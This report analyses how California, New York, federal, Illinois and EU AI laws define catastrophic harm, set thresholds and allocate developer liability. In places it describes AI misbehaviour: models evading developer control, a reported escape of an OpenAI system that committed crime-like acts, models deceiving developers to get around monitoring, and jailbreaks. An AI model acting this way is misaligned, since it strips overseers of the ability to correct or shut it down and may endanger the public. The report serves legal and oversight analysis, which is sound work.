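# Physical, infrastructure, biosecurity and cybersecurity harms as a legal category in AI developer liability

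## How the law can make a developer answer for harm

Since 2024, legislators in the United States and the European Union have begun to impose legal duties on companies whose AI models might cause certain severe harms. These usually include mass death or injury, very large property damage, disruption of critical infrastructure such as a power grid, help with biological and other weapons, and cyberattack. Legislators have no common name for these harms. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, used "critical harm", and SB 53, the California law that followed it, uses "catastrophic risk". This report uses "safety harm" as the general term.

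Frontier developers are the companies that train the largest general-purpose models, known as frontier models. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the AI evaluation group METR, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among them. Someone injured by a frontier model can already sue its developer under ordinary law, which the new statutes mostly leave unchanged.

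### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Tort law lets one private party recover money from another for harm, whether or not they had a contract. In the United States it is mainly state law, and judges made most of it. Suppose an attacker uses a frontier model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital loses access to its records for two days, and a patient suffers lasting injury because treatment comes too late. To win a negligence suit against the developer, the patient has to prove four things, each to the standard of "more likely than not".

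To succeed in negligence, the patient must first show that the developer owed people in the patient's position a duty of reasonable care. Anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk of physical harm generally owes this duty, though courts are more hesitant when the harm comes through a stranger's crime. The patient must then show breach, which means that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have taken, perhaps by releasing the model untested or ignoring a known way around its safeguards. The third element is causation. The patient must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that it belongs to the kind of risk that made the conduct careless, which lawyers call proximate cause. The claim probably fails on causation if the attacker could have done the same thing just as easily with free tools. The final element is damage, a loss of a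 kind that the law compensates. The patient's injury qualifies, but a supplier that lost only a few days' sales to the hospital may have no negligence claim, because courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss.

Product liability is a separate route, which lets a claimant sue whoever makes or sells a defective product. The defect can be an error in making the individual item, a bad design, or a missing warning. If the maker made the item incorrectly, it does not matter how careful the maker was. For a bad design, many American courts require the claimant to show that a safer, practical alternative existed, which is close to a negligence inquiry. Courts have also not settled the preliminary question of when software counts as a product and when it counts as a service.

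Under strict liability, a claimant must prove causation and damage but does not have to prove breach, meaning that the defendant was careless. Courts impose strict liability for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, the standard example being blasting with explosives. It is disputed whether training or releasing a frontier model belongs on that list.

Writers on AI policy sometimes use "strict liability" more loosely. In *California's SB 53*, for example, the Future of Privacy Forum uses the heading "strict liability" for a clause in the original version of New York's RAISE Act that prohibited deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A tort lawyer would not call this strict liability, because the word "unreasonable" requires a judgment about the developer's conduct and the sanction was a penalty rather than compensation.

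### Three uses of a harm category

After a legislature defines a category of safety harm, it still has to decide what legal consequences the category carries, and that decision matters more to an injured person than the definition.

The law can use this category to set duties that a developer owes to a regulator. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and all frontier developers to publish a report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the California attorney general enforces these duties through civil actions, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can violate the law without causing harm, for example by failing to publish its plan. Kodama and Chen add that a large developer can also be penalized for departing from its own plan. However, a developer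 that meets all these duties does not violate SB 53 even if its model contributes to a disaster.

A second use of the category is to let people who suffer a harm in it claim compensation from the developer, with the statute setting out what they must prove. **Most of the laws enacted so far impose duties of disclosure and process but create no new claim for victims.** The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is a pending bill that would not create one either. Attorneys general would collect penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, and injured people would receive none of that money. Outside groups are still requesting liability rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, included AI liability rules in its proposals to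 Congress that month, along with mandatory incident reporting.

A duty owed to a regulator can still help a victim indirectly. In many American states, a court may treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the claimant from that sort of harm. It is uncertain how far courts will extend this doctrine to a statute about disclosure. Even where the doctrine does not apply, the claimant's lawyers can compare the company's conduct with its published safety plan, and they may learn from an incident report what went wrong.

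The third use is to mark out harms for which victims *cannot* sue. Illinois SB 3444, a bill separate from the law that Illinois enacted, would use the category to limit developers' liability. The FRONTIER Act would shield auditors. It would require the biggest developers to hire an independent verification organization, an outside assessor with a federal license, and would make that assessor immune under federal and state law from all claims for loss resulting from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the assessor's willful misconduct. The claimant would have to prove the misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a heavier burden than usual, and would lose automatically if the assessor had acted consistently with its statutory obligations.

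If a model with a clean assessment contributed to a cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage to a port, the port could sue the developer under ordinary state law, though that claim may be weak. It could not sue the assessor, even if the assessment was careless or dishonest, because the port's loss is property damage and the exception covers only death and bodily injury. This exception is the only provision in the bill that gives an injured person a federal claim against anyone.

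### Which models and which companies

Nearly all of these laws start with a threshold for the computation used to train a model, usually 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications. Under SB 53, the Future of Privacy Forum explains, the count includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A company also becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, even if it has not finished or released anything.

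Computation measures a model's size and only roughly indicates how dangerous it is. A modest model that was very good at one dangerous task would fall below the threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Kodama and Chen note that the Act's safety requirements apply to every company above that threshold with a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver.

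Legislators then add a financial test so that the heaviest duties fall on firms that can afford them. SB 53 uses annual revenue above $500 million. The original RAISE Act used a threshold of $100 million in spending on computing. The FRONTIER Act combines revenue and spending, counts a company's affiliates, covers the previous 36 months instead of one year, and has two tiers.

| Instrument | Status on December 1, 2026 | Size of model | Test of the company |
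|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Enacted, in force | More than 10^26 operations | "Large": over $500 million annual revenue |
| RAISE Act (New York), original version | Signed, then amended; in force from January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $100 million spent on computing |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Enacted, enforceable since August 2026 | 10^25 operations | None |
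| HB 286 (Utah) | Died in the state senate, 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Heaviest duties from $500 million annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act (federal), "large" tier | Pending bill | More than 10^26 operations | Over $50 million revenue *and* at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act (federal), "very large" tier | Pending bill | More than 10^26 operations | Over $5 billion revenue *and* at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months |

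The federal revenue threshold for the "large" tier, unlike California's, covers three years. It is $50 million, or about $17 million a year, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models. The spending test matters more. It would cover a laboratory that has raised a great deal of money and sold almost nothing, which California would leave in its lighter tier. A laboratory with no revenue at all would still fall outside the federal "large" tier, whatever it spent. Under the bill, every frontier developer would have to publish reports on its models and report incidents. A large developer would also need a published safety plan and a yearly audit of whether it follows that plan. Only a very large developer would need the licensed assessor, who judges whether the plan is adequate.

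Fixed numerical thresholds become outdated in this field. California's Department of Technology may recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them. The FRONTIER Act would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The bill would require the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances are a reason to lower the computation threshold, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, but only Congress could lower it.

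### The instruments in order of date

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the bill would have required developers to have safety protocols and a means of full shutdown before training began, undergo annual outside audits, and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Newsom convened experts to advise on a replacement, which became SB 53, and signed it on September 29, 2025. SB 53 still addresses catastrophic harm but dropped all of those provisions, replacing the 72-hour deadline with a 15-day deadline for most incident reports.

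New York followed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature amended it in March 2026, under a New York practice in which the governor negotiates changes as a condition of signing. The original text banned the deployment of unreasonably risky models and set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The amendment moved the act closer to California's model, so anything written about RAISE before that month may not describe the current law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois enacted the third state law of this kind, SB 315, in July 2026.

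Utah nearly joined them. Its HB 286 passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect before the power to enforce them, which Kodama and Chen date to August 2026. Companies may comply by following a Code of Practice that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Those that decline to sign, such as Meta, must show that they have other adequate means of complying.

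During the same period, the federal government tried to restrain the states. An executive order of December 11, 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A legislative framework and a proposed agency statement followed, but none of the three measures was a statute, as Broadband Breakfast notes in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The state frontier laws stand unless Congress or a court displaces them.

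Congress has begun to consider safety duties for AI developers. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined safety duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft and introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on July 23 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). News had just broken that an OpenAI system had escaped the company's controls and done things that would have been crimes if a person had done them. A Los Angeles Times commentary, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling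 AI* (2026), called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far.

For victims, the FRONTIER Act may matter most for what it would leave to the states. It would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, the three areas that SB 53 and its successors cover. But it expressly preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, and negligence and product liability are such laws. On this reading, the Act could displace most of the state frontier laws while leaving the hospital patient's claim unchanged. A state law that created a special claim against AI developers is a harder case, because the savings clause would not cover it but it does not obviously fall within the three barred areas either.

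While the bill waited in committee, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US AI accord* (Business Standard) sets out its four layers. First, each company monitors its models during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure the models do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The accord names no common auditor or standard testing method.

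Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord's terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves. That is a fair description of its legal force, since it creates no regulatory duty and no legal claim. The accord could still be used in court, because judges accept an industry's own standards as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what reasonable care requires. A company that signed it and then skipped the outside audit might have to justify that decision to a jury.

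Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterm elections, which changed the federal bill's prospects. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would replace the bill's limit on state law with a federal minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast noted in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) that she had not released the full text. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by December 1, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced unless the House and Senate pass the July version by early January 2027, when this Congress ends and its pending bills lapse.

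## The parts of a statutory definition

California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" in one long sentence and then lists three exclusions. A risk counts only if it meets every condition in the sentence and falls under none of the exclusions. In 2026, the New York State Legislature replaced the original definition in its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* with California's. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes the two states' definitions as identical. The pending FRONTIER Act uses an edited version of the same sentence.

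### California's definition, clause by clause

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, gives the text of the law. In outline, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large loss in a single incident in which the model does one of three listed things.

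A risk is normally foreseeable in law if a reasonable person in the developer's position would have anticipated it, so a developer probably cannot escape the definition by declining to look for risks. "Material" excludes risks too small to matter, but SB 53 attaches no probability to the word. Most people would call a one-in-a-thousand chance of hundreds of deaths material and a one-in-a-billion chance immaterial. The developer is the first to judge the cases in between, because SB 53 requires each large developer to publish how it sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

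The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. Deployment means making the model available to outsiders. The other three terms extend the definition to unreleased models. A developer that keeps a model on a poorly secured server creates a risk through storage, since a thief could copy the model and run it without safeguards. A developer that lets an unreleased model operate freely on its own networks creates a risk through use.

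The developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the loss, but it does not have to be the only, main or direct cause. The loss must involve either more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

All of this loss must arise from a single incident, which excludes harm that builds up slowly. If a model gave slightly wrong advice to thousands of patients and 60 of them died over a year, each death would most likely be a separate incident, and none would reach the threshold. SB 53 does not define "incident", so it is unclear how a court would treat one flaw that caused 60 deaths in 40 hospitals on the same morning.

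The incident must also follow one of three routes:

- The model provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and its conduct is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

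The list of crimes is short. Arson and manslaughter, for example, are not on it.

SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk from the definition. The first is risk from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. The second is risk from lawful federal government activity, such as a military operation that used the model. The third is risk from harm that the model caused in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. The third exclusion adds little, since the main sentence already requires material contribution, but it offers some reassurance to a developer whose model is one component of a larger product. A fall in a company's share value also does not count as property damage.

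Several of these limits were added late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing two days before the session ended, lists the exemptions for public information, federal activity and share values among changes meant to answer the bill's opponents. The same round of amendments merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of "catastrophic risk", which probably explains why the routes read like a list of abilities a developer should test its model for.

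### Why evasion of control is on the list

Evasion of control, unlike weapons assistance or autonomous crime, does not imply a victim. A model could copy itself to a server its developer does not know about and then remain inactive, harming no one. SB 53 treats such an escape as a catastrophic risk only if there is also a foreseeable and material risk that it will cause a loss above the threshold.

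Legislators had good reason to list evasion anyway. A developer that loses control of a misbehaving model can no longer shut it down, restrict who uses it or correct it with more training, and the damage may keep growing.

It is also hard to predict what form the damage would take. Because evasion is a route, the definition covers any loss above the threshold that arises from an escape, even if the model commits none of the four named crimes. For example, an escaped model could overload an emergency telephone system while pursuing some other task, and 60 people could die waiting for ambulances. The evasion route would cover this case, even though it is not murder and may not be a cyberattack.

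The legislature's findings, a preamble giving its reasons for acting, mention risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and list loss of control alongside hacking and biological attacks. Evasion is the main way a malfunction can meet the definition, because weapons assistance normally involves a person with bad intentions and the named crimes generally require intent.

The meaning of "evading" is less clear. Users sometimes trick a model into ignoring its developer's restrictions, a practice called jailbreaking. The developer's control has failed, but the model is doing what its user wants. On the natural reading, this is not evasion, because the user, not the model, has got around the control. If a court counted jailbreaks as evasion, the other routes would be nearly redundant, because much deliberate misuse starts with a jailbreak.

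The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required a developer's safety plan to describe how the developer would test whether a model could evade control in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. A loss caused by an escaped model would still have counted as critical harm only if the model had helped with a weapon or if its conduct would have been a crime.

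### Seven definitions side by side

The other texts in the table below come from different stages of lawmaking. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) is the final version, which both houses passed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) is SB 3444 as its sponsor introduced it in February 2026. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (the ARCH Act) is a model bill, meaning a draft that state legislatures can adopt. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes and interprets the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident".

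| Text and status | Term | Loss required | Route required | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, enacted) and amended RAISE Act (New York, enacted) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property, in a single incident | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; cyberattack or named crime without meaningful human oversight; evasion of control | Materially contribute |
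| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Critical harm | "Mass casualties" or, except for weapons, $500 million in damage | Weapon of the same kinds; cyberattack on critical infrastructure; crime with limited human oversight; *or* other grave harm of comparable severity | Caused or materially enabled |
| Original RAISE Act (New York, signed, then replaced) | Critical harm | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion | Weapon of the same kinds; crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence without meaningful human intervention | Caused or materially enabled |
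| SB 3444 (Illinois, bill as introduced) | Critical harm | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion | As in the original RAISE Act, but including crimes of ordinary negligence | Caused or materially enabled |
| FRONTIER Act (federal, pending bill) | Catastrophic risk | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, with cyber weapons added and "expert-level" replaced by "not publicly available" | Materially contribute |
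| ARCH Act (model bill) | Catastrophic harm | 100 deaths or 500 substantial injuries, in one event or over 12 months; *or* more than $1 billion in property over 12 months; *or* significant disruption of critical infrastructure | None | Caused |
| EU AI Act (enacted) | Serious incident | One death or serious harm to one person's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious harm to property or the environment; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | None | Directly or indirectly leads to |

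Small differences in wording can change what a definition covers. SB 53 names four crimes, while the original RAISE Act included every offense in New York's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Human oversight had only to be "limited" for SB 1047's definition to apply, so it would have covered a model whose operator occasionally glanced at its work. SB 53's definition applies only if oversight is absent or meaningless.

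The original RAISE Act also contained a proviso about harm that another person inflicts using the model. Gluck notes that the amended version dropped the proviso's requirements that the developer's conduct be a "substantial factor" and the harm a "probable consequence".

### A list of routes or the outcome alone

The ARCH Act and the EU definition depend on the outcome and on whether an AI model or system caused it. Every other text in the table combines a threshold with a list of ways the harm can come about. SB 1047's list included a catch-all for comparable harms. The other lists have no catch-all, so a loss of any size is outside the definition if it came about in an unlisted way.

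Suppose several hospital chains let a frontier model set drug doses without a doctor's review, and an error in how the model reads a common kidney test kills 120 patients over six months. No one has made a weapon, and the model has stayed under control. A person who made the same mistake would not ordinarily be guilty of murder or assault. SB 53's definition therefore does not cover the deaths, and they would probably also fail its single-incident condition. The original RAISE Act might have covered them, but only if a human who set those doses would have been reckless or grossly negligent. Under the ARCH Act, the 120 deaths would count together because they fall within 12 months. In Europe, the first death alone would be a serious incident.

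As the hospital deaths show, a closed list covers only the routes to harm that legislators have thought of. SB 53 has no procedure for updating its list. The California Department of Technology's yearly review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the definition of catastrophic risk. If a new route to mass harm appears, the legislature has to pass an amendment to add it, quite possibly after the first disaster.

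Still, there is a strong practical case for a list. A developer can test whether its model helps with a biological weapon, breaks into computers or tries to escape monitoring, but it can't test for every way a general-purpose model might contribute to 50 deaths. With a list, a regulator also knows what a safety plan has to address. SB 53 mainly uses its definition to impose a duty to plan and test, and for that purpose I think these advantages outweigh the gaps. They matter much less for compensation, because testing is over by then and the families of the dead have the same need however the harm happened.

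SB 1047 tried to avoid gaps in its list of harms by adding, after three specific categories, "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. Because these harms had to be comparable in severity rather than in kind, 120 deaths from wrong doses might have qualified. A developer would have replied that courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as limited to things like those before it, and that the specific categories all concern weapons, attacks or criminal conduct.

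The uncertainty would have mattered because SB 1047 prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, a developer would have had to guess which unlisted harms a court might later treat as comparable to the listed ones. SB 53 has no such catch-all category. Its closest equivalent is evasion of control, which applies only when the model has escaped someone's control.

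An outcome test avoids this guesswork about how harm comes about, but it also covers ordinary accidents. The European Commission's draft guidance on AI systems in sensitive uses such as medicine, hiring and credit gives the example of a system that misreads a scan and leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Under the guidance, serious harm to health can include a longer hospital stay. Property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the item for its intended purpose and the damage exceeds 5 percent of the purchase price, so a single wrecked machine could qualify.

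The guidance excludes harm that results from users' unexpected errors and limits the definition to intended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Even so, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined.

A definition this wide is tolerable in the EU partly because it mainly triggers a duty to report and investigate. The ARCH Act attaches strict liability to the outcome, so it needs a much higher threshold to exclude everyday accidents. Its numbers may still be too low. The bill adds up deaths over 12 months across all of a developer's models, even if the accidents are unrelated. A developer with 500 million users would reach 100 deaths at a rate of one death per five million users a year. The bill makes no allowance for lives the same models save.

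In return, victims would have much less to prove under the ARCH Act. Someone relying on SB 53's second route would need evidence that no human meaningfully supervised the model, and most of that evidence would be in the records of the developer or the company using the model. One stated purpose of the ARCH Act is to give victims a remedy without proof of "absence of human control". It would also bar a developer from arguing in its defense that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

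SB 3444 would use its definition to limit liability, so a wider definition would protect developers in more cases. If the dosing error had killed 99 patients, it would fall outside the definition, and their families could sue for negligence under ordinary law. At 100 deaths, the limit could apply if similar conduct by a human would have been a crime of negligence. If the developer had also published the required documents and followed its safety plan, the families would have to show that it caused the deaths intentionally or recklessly.

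### Defining a risk and defining a harm

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define a risk, while the other texts in the table define something that has already happened. The Commission's guidance notes that the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, makes a similar distinction. The OECD calls an event an "AI incident" if AI results in actual harm and an "AI hazard" if the harm is only potential.

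A developer can break a law about risk without hurting anyone. Suppose a company finds in testing that its new model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent, but announces that the model poses no such danger. It has violated SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, even if no one ever asks the model about nerve agents. By contrast, the ARCH Act imposes liability only for harm that has occurred, so a reckless developer whose model causes no harm is not liable under it.

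If a legislature bases a duty on the risk of a defined harm, a developer can breach the duty before any harm occurs. The original RAISE Act did this by banning deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a developer could have violated it on the day of release.

A defined risk can also be weighed against benefits. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer's precautions are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This comparison would make no sense for a harm that had already occurred.

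The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", and it also refers to the "systemic risks" that these models pose. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* notes that the description of systemic risk uses plurals such as "major accidents", whereas harm to one person is enough to meet the definition of a serious incident. The terms therefore differ in scale, although a systemic risk may lead to a serious incident.

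Laws that define the incidents developers must report involve the same choice between risk and harm. Under SB 53, theft of a model or loss of control over it is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. One category still requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

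The FRONTIER Act removes the injury requirement for both theft and loss of control. An escape like the one at OpenAI that became public shortly before the bill was introduced would count as an incident under the federal bill even if it injured no one. Under California law, it would count only if someone had been hurt or if the model's deception met the test for the remaining category.

SB 53 also treats as an incident any harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". This phrase incorporates the full definition of catastrophic risk, including the word "foreseeable". After a disaster that killed 200 people, a developer could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialized because no reasonable company would have anticipated the disaster. If the model had not escaped control and no one had stolen or tampered with it, the developer might then have no duty under SB 53 to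 report the deaths.

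## Death, injury and property damage: where the threshold lies

Most of these statutes set a minimum size for the harm, usually 50 or 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage. A harm below both minimums falls outside the definition, even if it was caused in a way the statute lists. How much these minimums exclude depends on which losses a court may add together.

### Counting people

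SB 53, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers a risk of "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". Deaths and serious injuries are counted together, so 51 serious injuries are enough even if nobody dies. The FRONTIER Act and the New York State Senate's amended text of the RAISE Act have the same rule. The original RAISE Act also combined deaths and serious injuries but required 100 or more, as Illinois SB 3444 would.

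New York's amendment roughly halved the number of casualties needed to meet the threshold, though it made the act milder in other ways. It cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Under these American laws, either casualties or damage can meet the threshold, and serious injuries count as well as deaths. Summaries often make the threshold sound higher. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the figures as "more than 50–100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damages", which omits injuries and joins the two conditions with "and".

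The ARCH Act, the model bill, counts deaths and injuries separately. It requires either 100 deaths or 500 people with a "substantial physical injury or illness". A disaster that killed 99 people and badly injured 499 would meet neither threshold, although it would have nearly 12 times as many casualties as SB 53 requires.

Neither SB 3444 nor the FRONTIER Act defines "serious injury", so a court would have to take a definition from elsewhere, and the available definitions differ. The battery provisions of California's Penal Code include concussions and broken bones in "serious bodily injury". A common definition in federal criminal law requires a substantial risk of death, extreme pain, obvious and lasting disfigurement, or lasting impairment of a bodily or mental function. If an explosion killed 20 people and broke the bones of 35 others, who recovered within weeks, the total of deaths and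 serious injuries would be 55 under the California definition and could be close to 20 under the federal one.

The two bills also set no date for counting victims. After the release of a radioactive substance, some victims might fall ill only years later, so an incident initially below the threshold could eventually exceed it.

### One incident or a year's total

*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, describes a draft that required more than 100 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By September the legislature had lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50 and deleted "scheme, or course of conduct", so the harm had to arise from a single incident.

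The deletion matters when the harm is spread across many separate events. Suppose an AI agent, working unsupervised, breaks into 250 companies over four months and steals $5 million from each, for a total of $1.25 billion. Under the July draft, this was plainly one scheme. Under the enacted law, a developer would argue that these were 250 incidents and cite the deletion as evidence that the legislature meant to exclude schemes. Courts often accept such arguments from a bill's drafting history. The developer's argument is weaker if all the losses happen at once, because deaths in 40 hospitals on the morning after a faulty update, for example, are easier to describe as one incident.

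Tsalidis's ARCH Act takes the opposite approach. As an alternative to counting deaths from one event, it lets a claimant add up deaths over "any" 12-month period, which need not match a calendar year. If one developer's models were involved in an accident each month that killed 12 people, the total after eight months would be 96 deaths and the act would not apply. The ninth accident would bring the total to 108, and families from the first accident, who until then could sue only under ordinary law, could also sue under strict liability. They would have time to do so because the limitation period is six years from the discovery of the injury.

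A family relying on the yearly total has to prove that a model caused their own relative's death and that the same developer's models caused at least 99 others. Some of those deaths may have happened in other states, and the companies involved may have settled claims on confidential terms. The bill allows class actions, which would let families pool their evidence, but it creates no public register of deaths from which they could start.

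### What counts as property

The property damage threshold varies less than the casualty threshold. The vetoed SB 1047 set it at $500 million, and every subsequent American text in the comparison above sets it at $1 billion. SB 53's two thresholds imply that each death or serious injury is equivalent to about $20 million in property damage.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, "property" includes both tangible property, such as buildings and machines, and intangible property, such as patents, trade secrets and bank balances. Without this wording, a developer could argue that a cyberattack that wiped out a company's software had damaged no property, because the computers still worked.

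As in SB 53, a fall in a company's share price does not count toward the threshold. A company worth $3 trillion loses $1 billion in market value when its share price drops by about 0.03%, which can happen in a minute for no clear reason. If such losses counted, almost any embarrassing incident at a very large company would meet the threshold.

It is unclear whether copying information without deleting it counts as property damage or loss. If an AI agent copied a rival laboratory's unreleased model, which had cost $2 billion to train, the rival would still have the model but would have lost secrecy and a commercial lead. A court would probably need expert witnesses and a long trial to decide whether that was "damage to, or loss of," $2 billion of property, a smaller amount or nothing.

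The other is lost business. If an attack on a payment system closes thousands of shops for a week, the owners may lose $2 billion in sales even though the shops and their stock are undamaged. The law does not ordinarily treat future sales as property, so most of this loss would probably not count as property damage. Lost business may be the larger part of the harm from a cyberattack.

Other texts use different wording, which could decide a case. The ARCH Act covers "damage to property" but does not mention loss of property, so a $1.2 billion cryptocurrency theft might not qualify. Under SB 53 it clearly could, if the other conditions were met. The Illinois General Assembly text of SB 3444 refers to "damages to rights in property" and does not exclude share values. A developer seeking that bill's liability protection might therefore try to count a fall in share prices toward the $1 billion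 threshold.

The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its computing and financial thresholds, partly to keep up with inflation, but gives nobody the same power over the casualty and property figures. At 3 percent inflation, the $1 billion property threshold would be worth about $744 million in today's dollars after ten years, while the casualty threshold would stay the same.

### Three cases

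Applying SB 53 (enacted), SB 3444 (a bill) and the ARCH Act (a model for other bills) to the same facts shows their differences most clearly. In each example here, an AI agent with no meaningful human oversight attacks the control systems of furniture warehouses and starts fires. SB 53 and SB 3444 both list this as a way the harm can come about, while the ARCH Act doesn't require the harm to come about in any particular way. The developer could also have foreseen each incident, an assumption needed because SB 53 defines a risk rather than an event.

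In the first case, one attack kills 19 people, seriously injures 30 and destroys $900 million of buildings and stock. None of the three texts applies. The 49 casualties are too few and the damage is too small, and no text allows a shortfall in one to be made up by the other. The families and the warehouse owner can still sue for negligence. (Had the attack disrupted a power grid, the ARCH Act could have applied whatever the number of casualties, because it lists critical infrastructure separately.)

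If one attack killed 30 people and seriously injured 25, with modest property damage, the 55 casualties would be enough for SB 53. They would be too few for SB 3444, which requires 100, and for the ARCH Act, which requires either 100 deaths or 500 injuries. California could penalize the developer if it had failed to follow its published plan or report the incident, but SB 53 would give the victims' families no claim.

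In the third case, ten separate attacks in one year kill 12 people each. Three models from the same developer are involved, none in more than four attacks. SB 53 does not apply, since each incident has only 12 casualties. The ARCH Act applies because it adds up all 120 deaths. SB 3444 most likely does not apply, because it covers harm that "a frontier model" caused or materially enabled, and no single model contributed to more than 48 deaths.

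| Case | SB 53 | SB 3444 | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One incident: 49 casualties and $900 million of damage | No | No | No |
| One incident: 30 dead and 25 seriously injured | Yes | No | No |
| Ten incidents in a year: 12 dead in each, spread over three models | No | Probably not | Yes |

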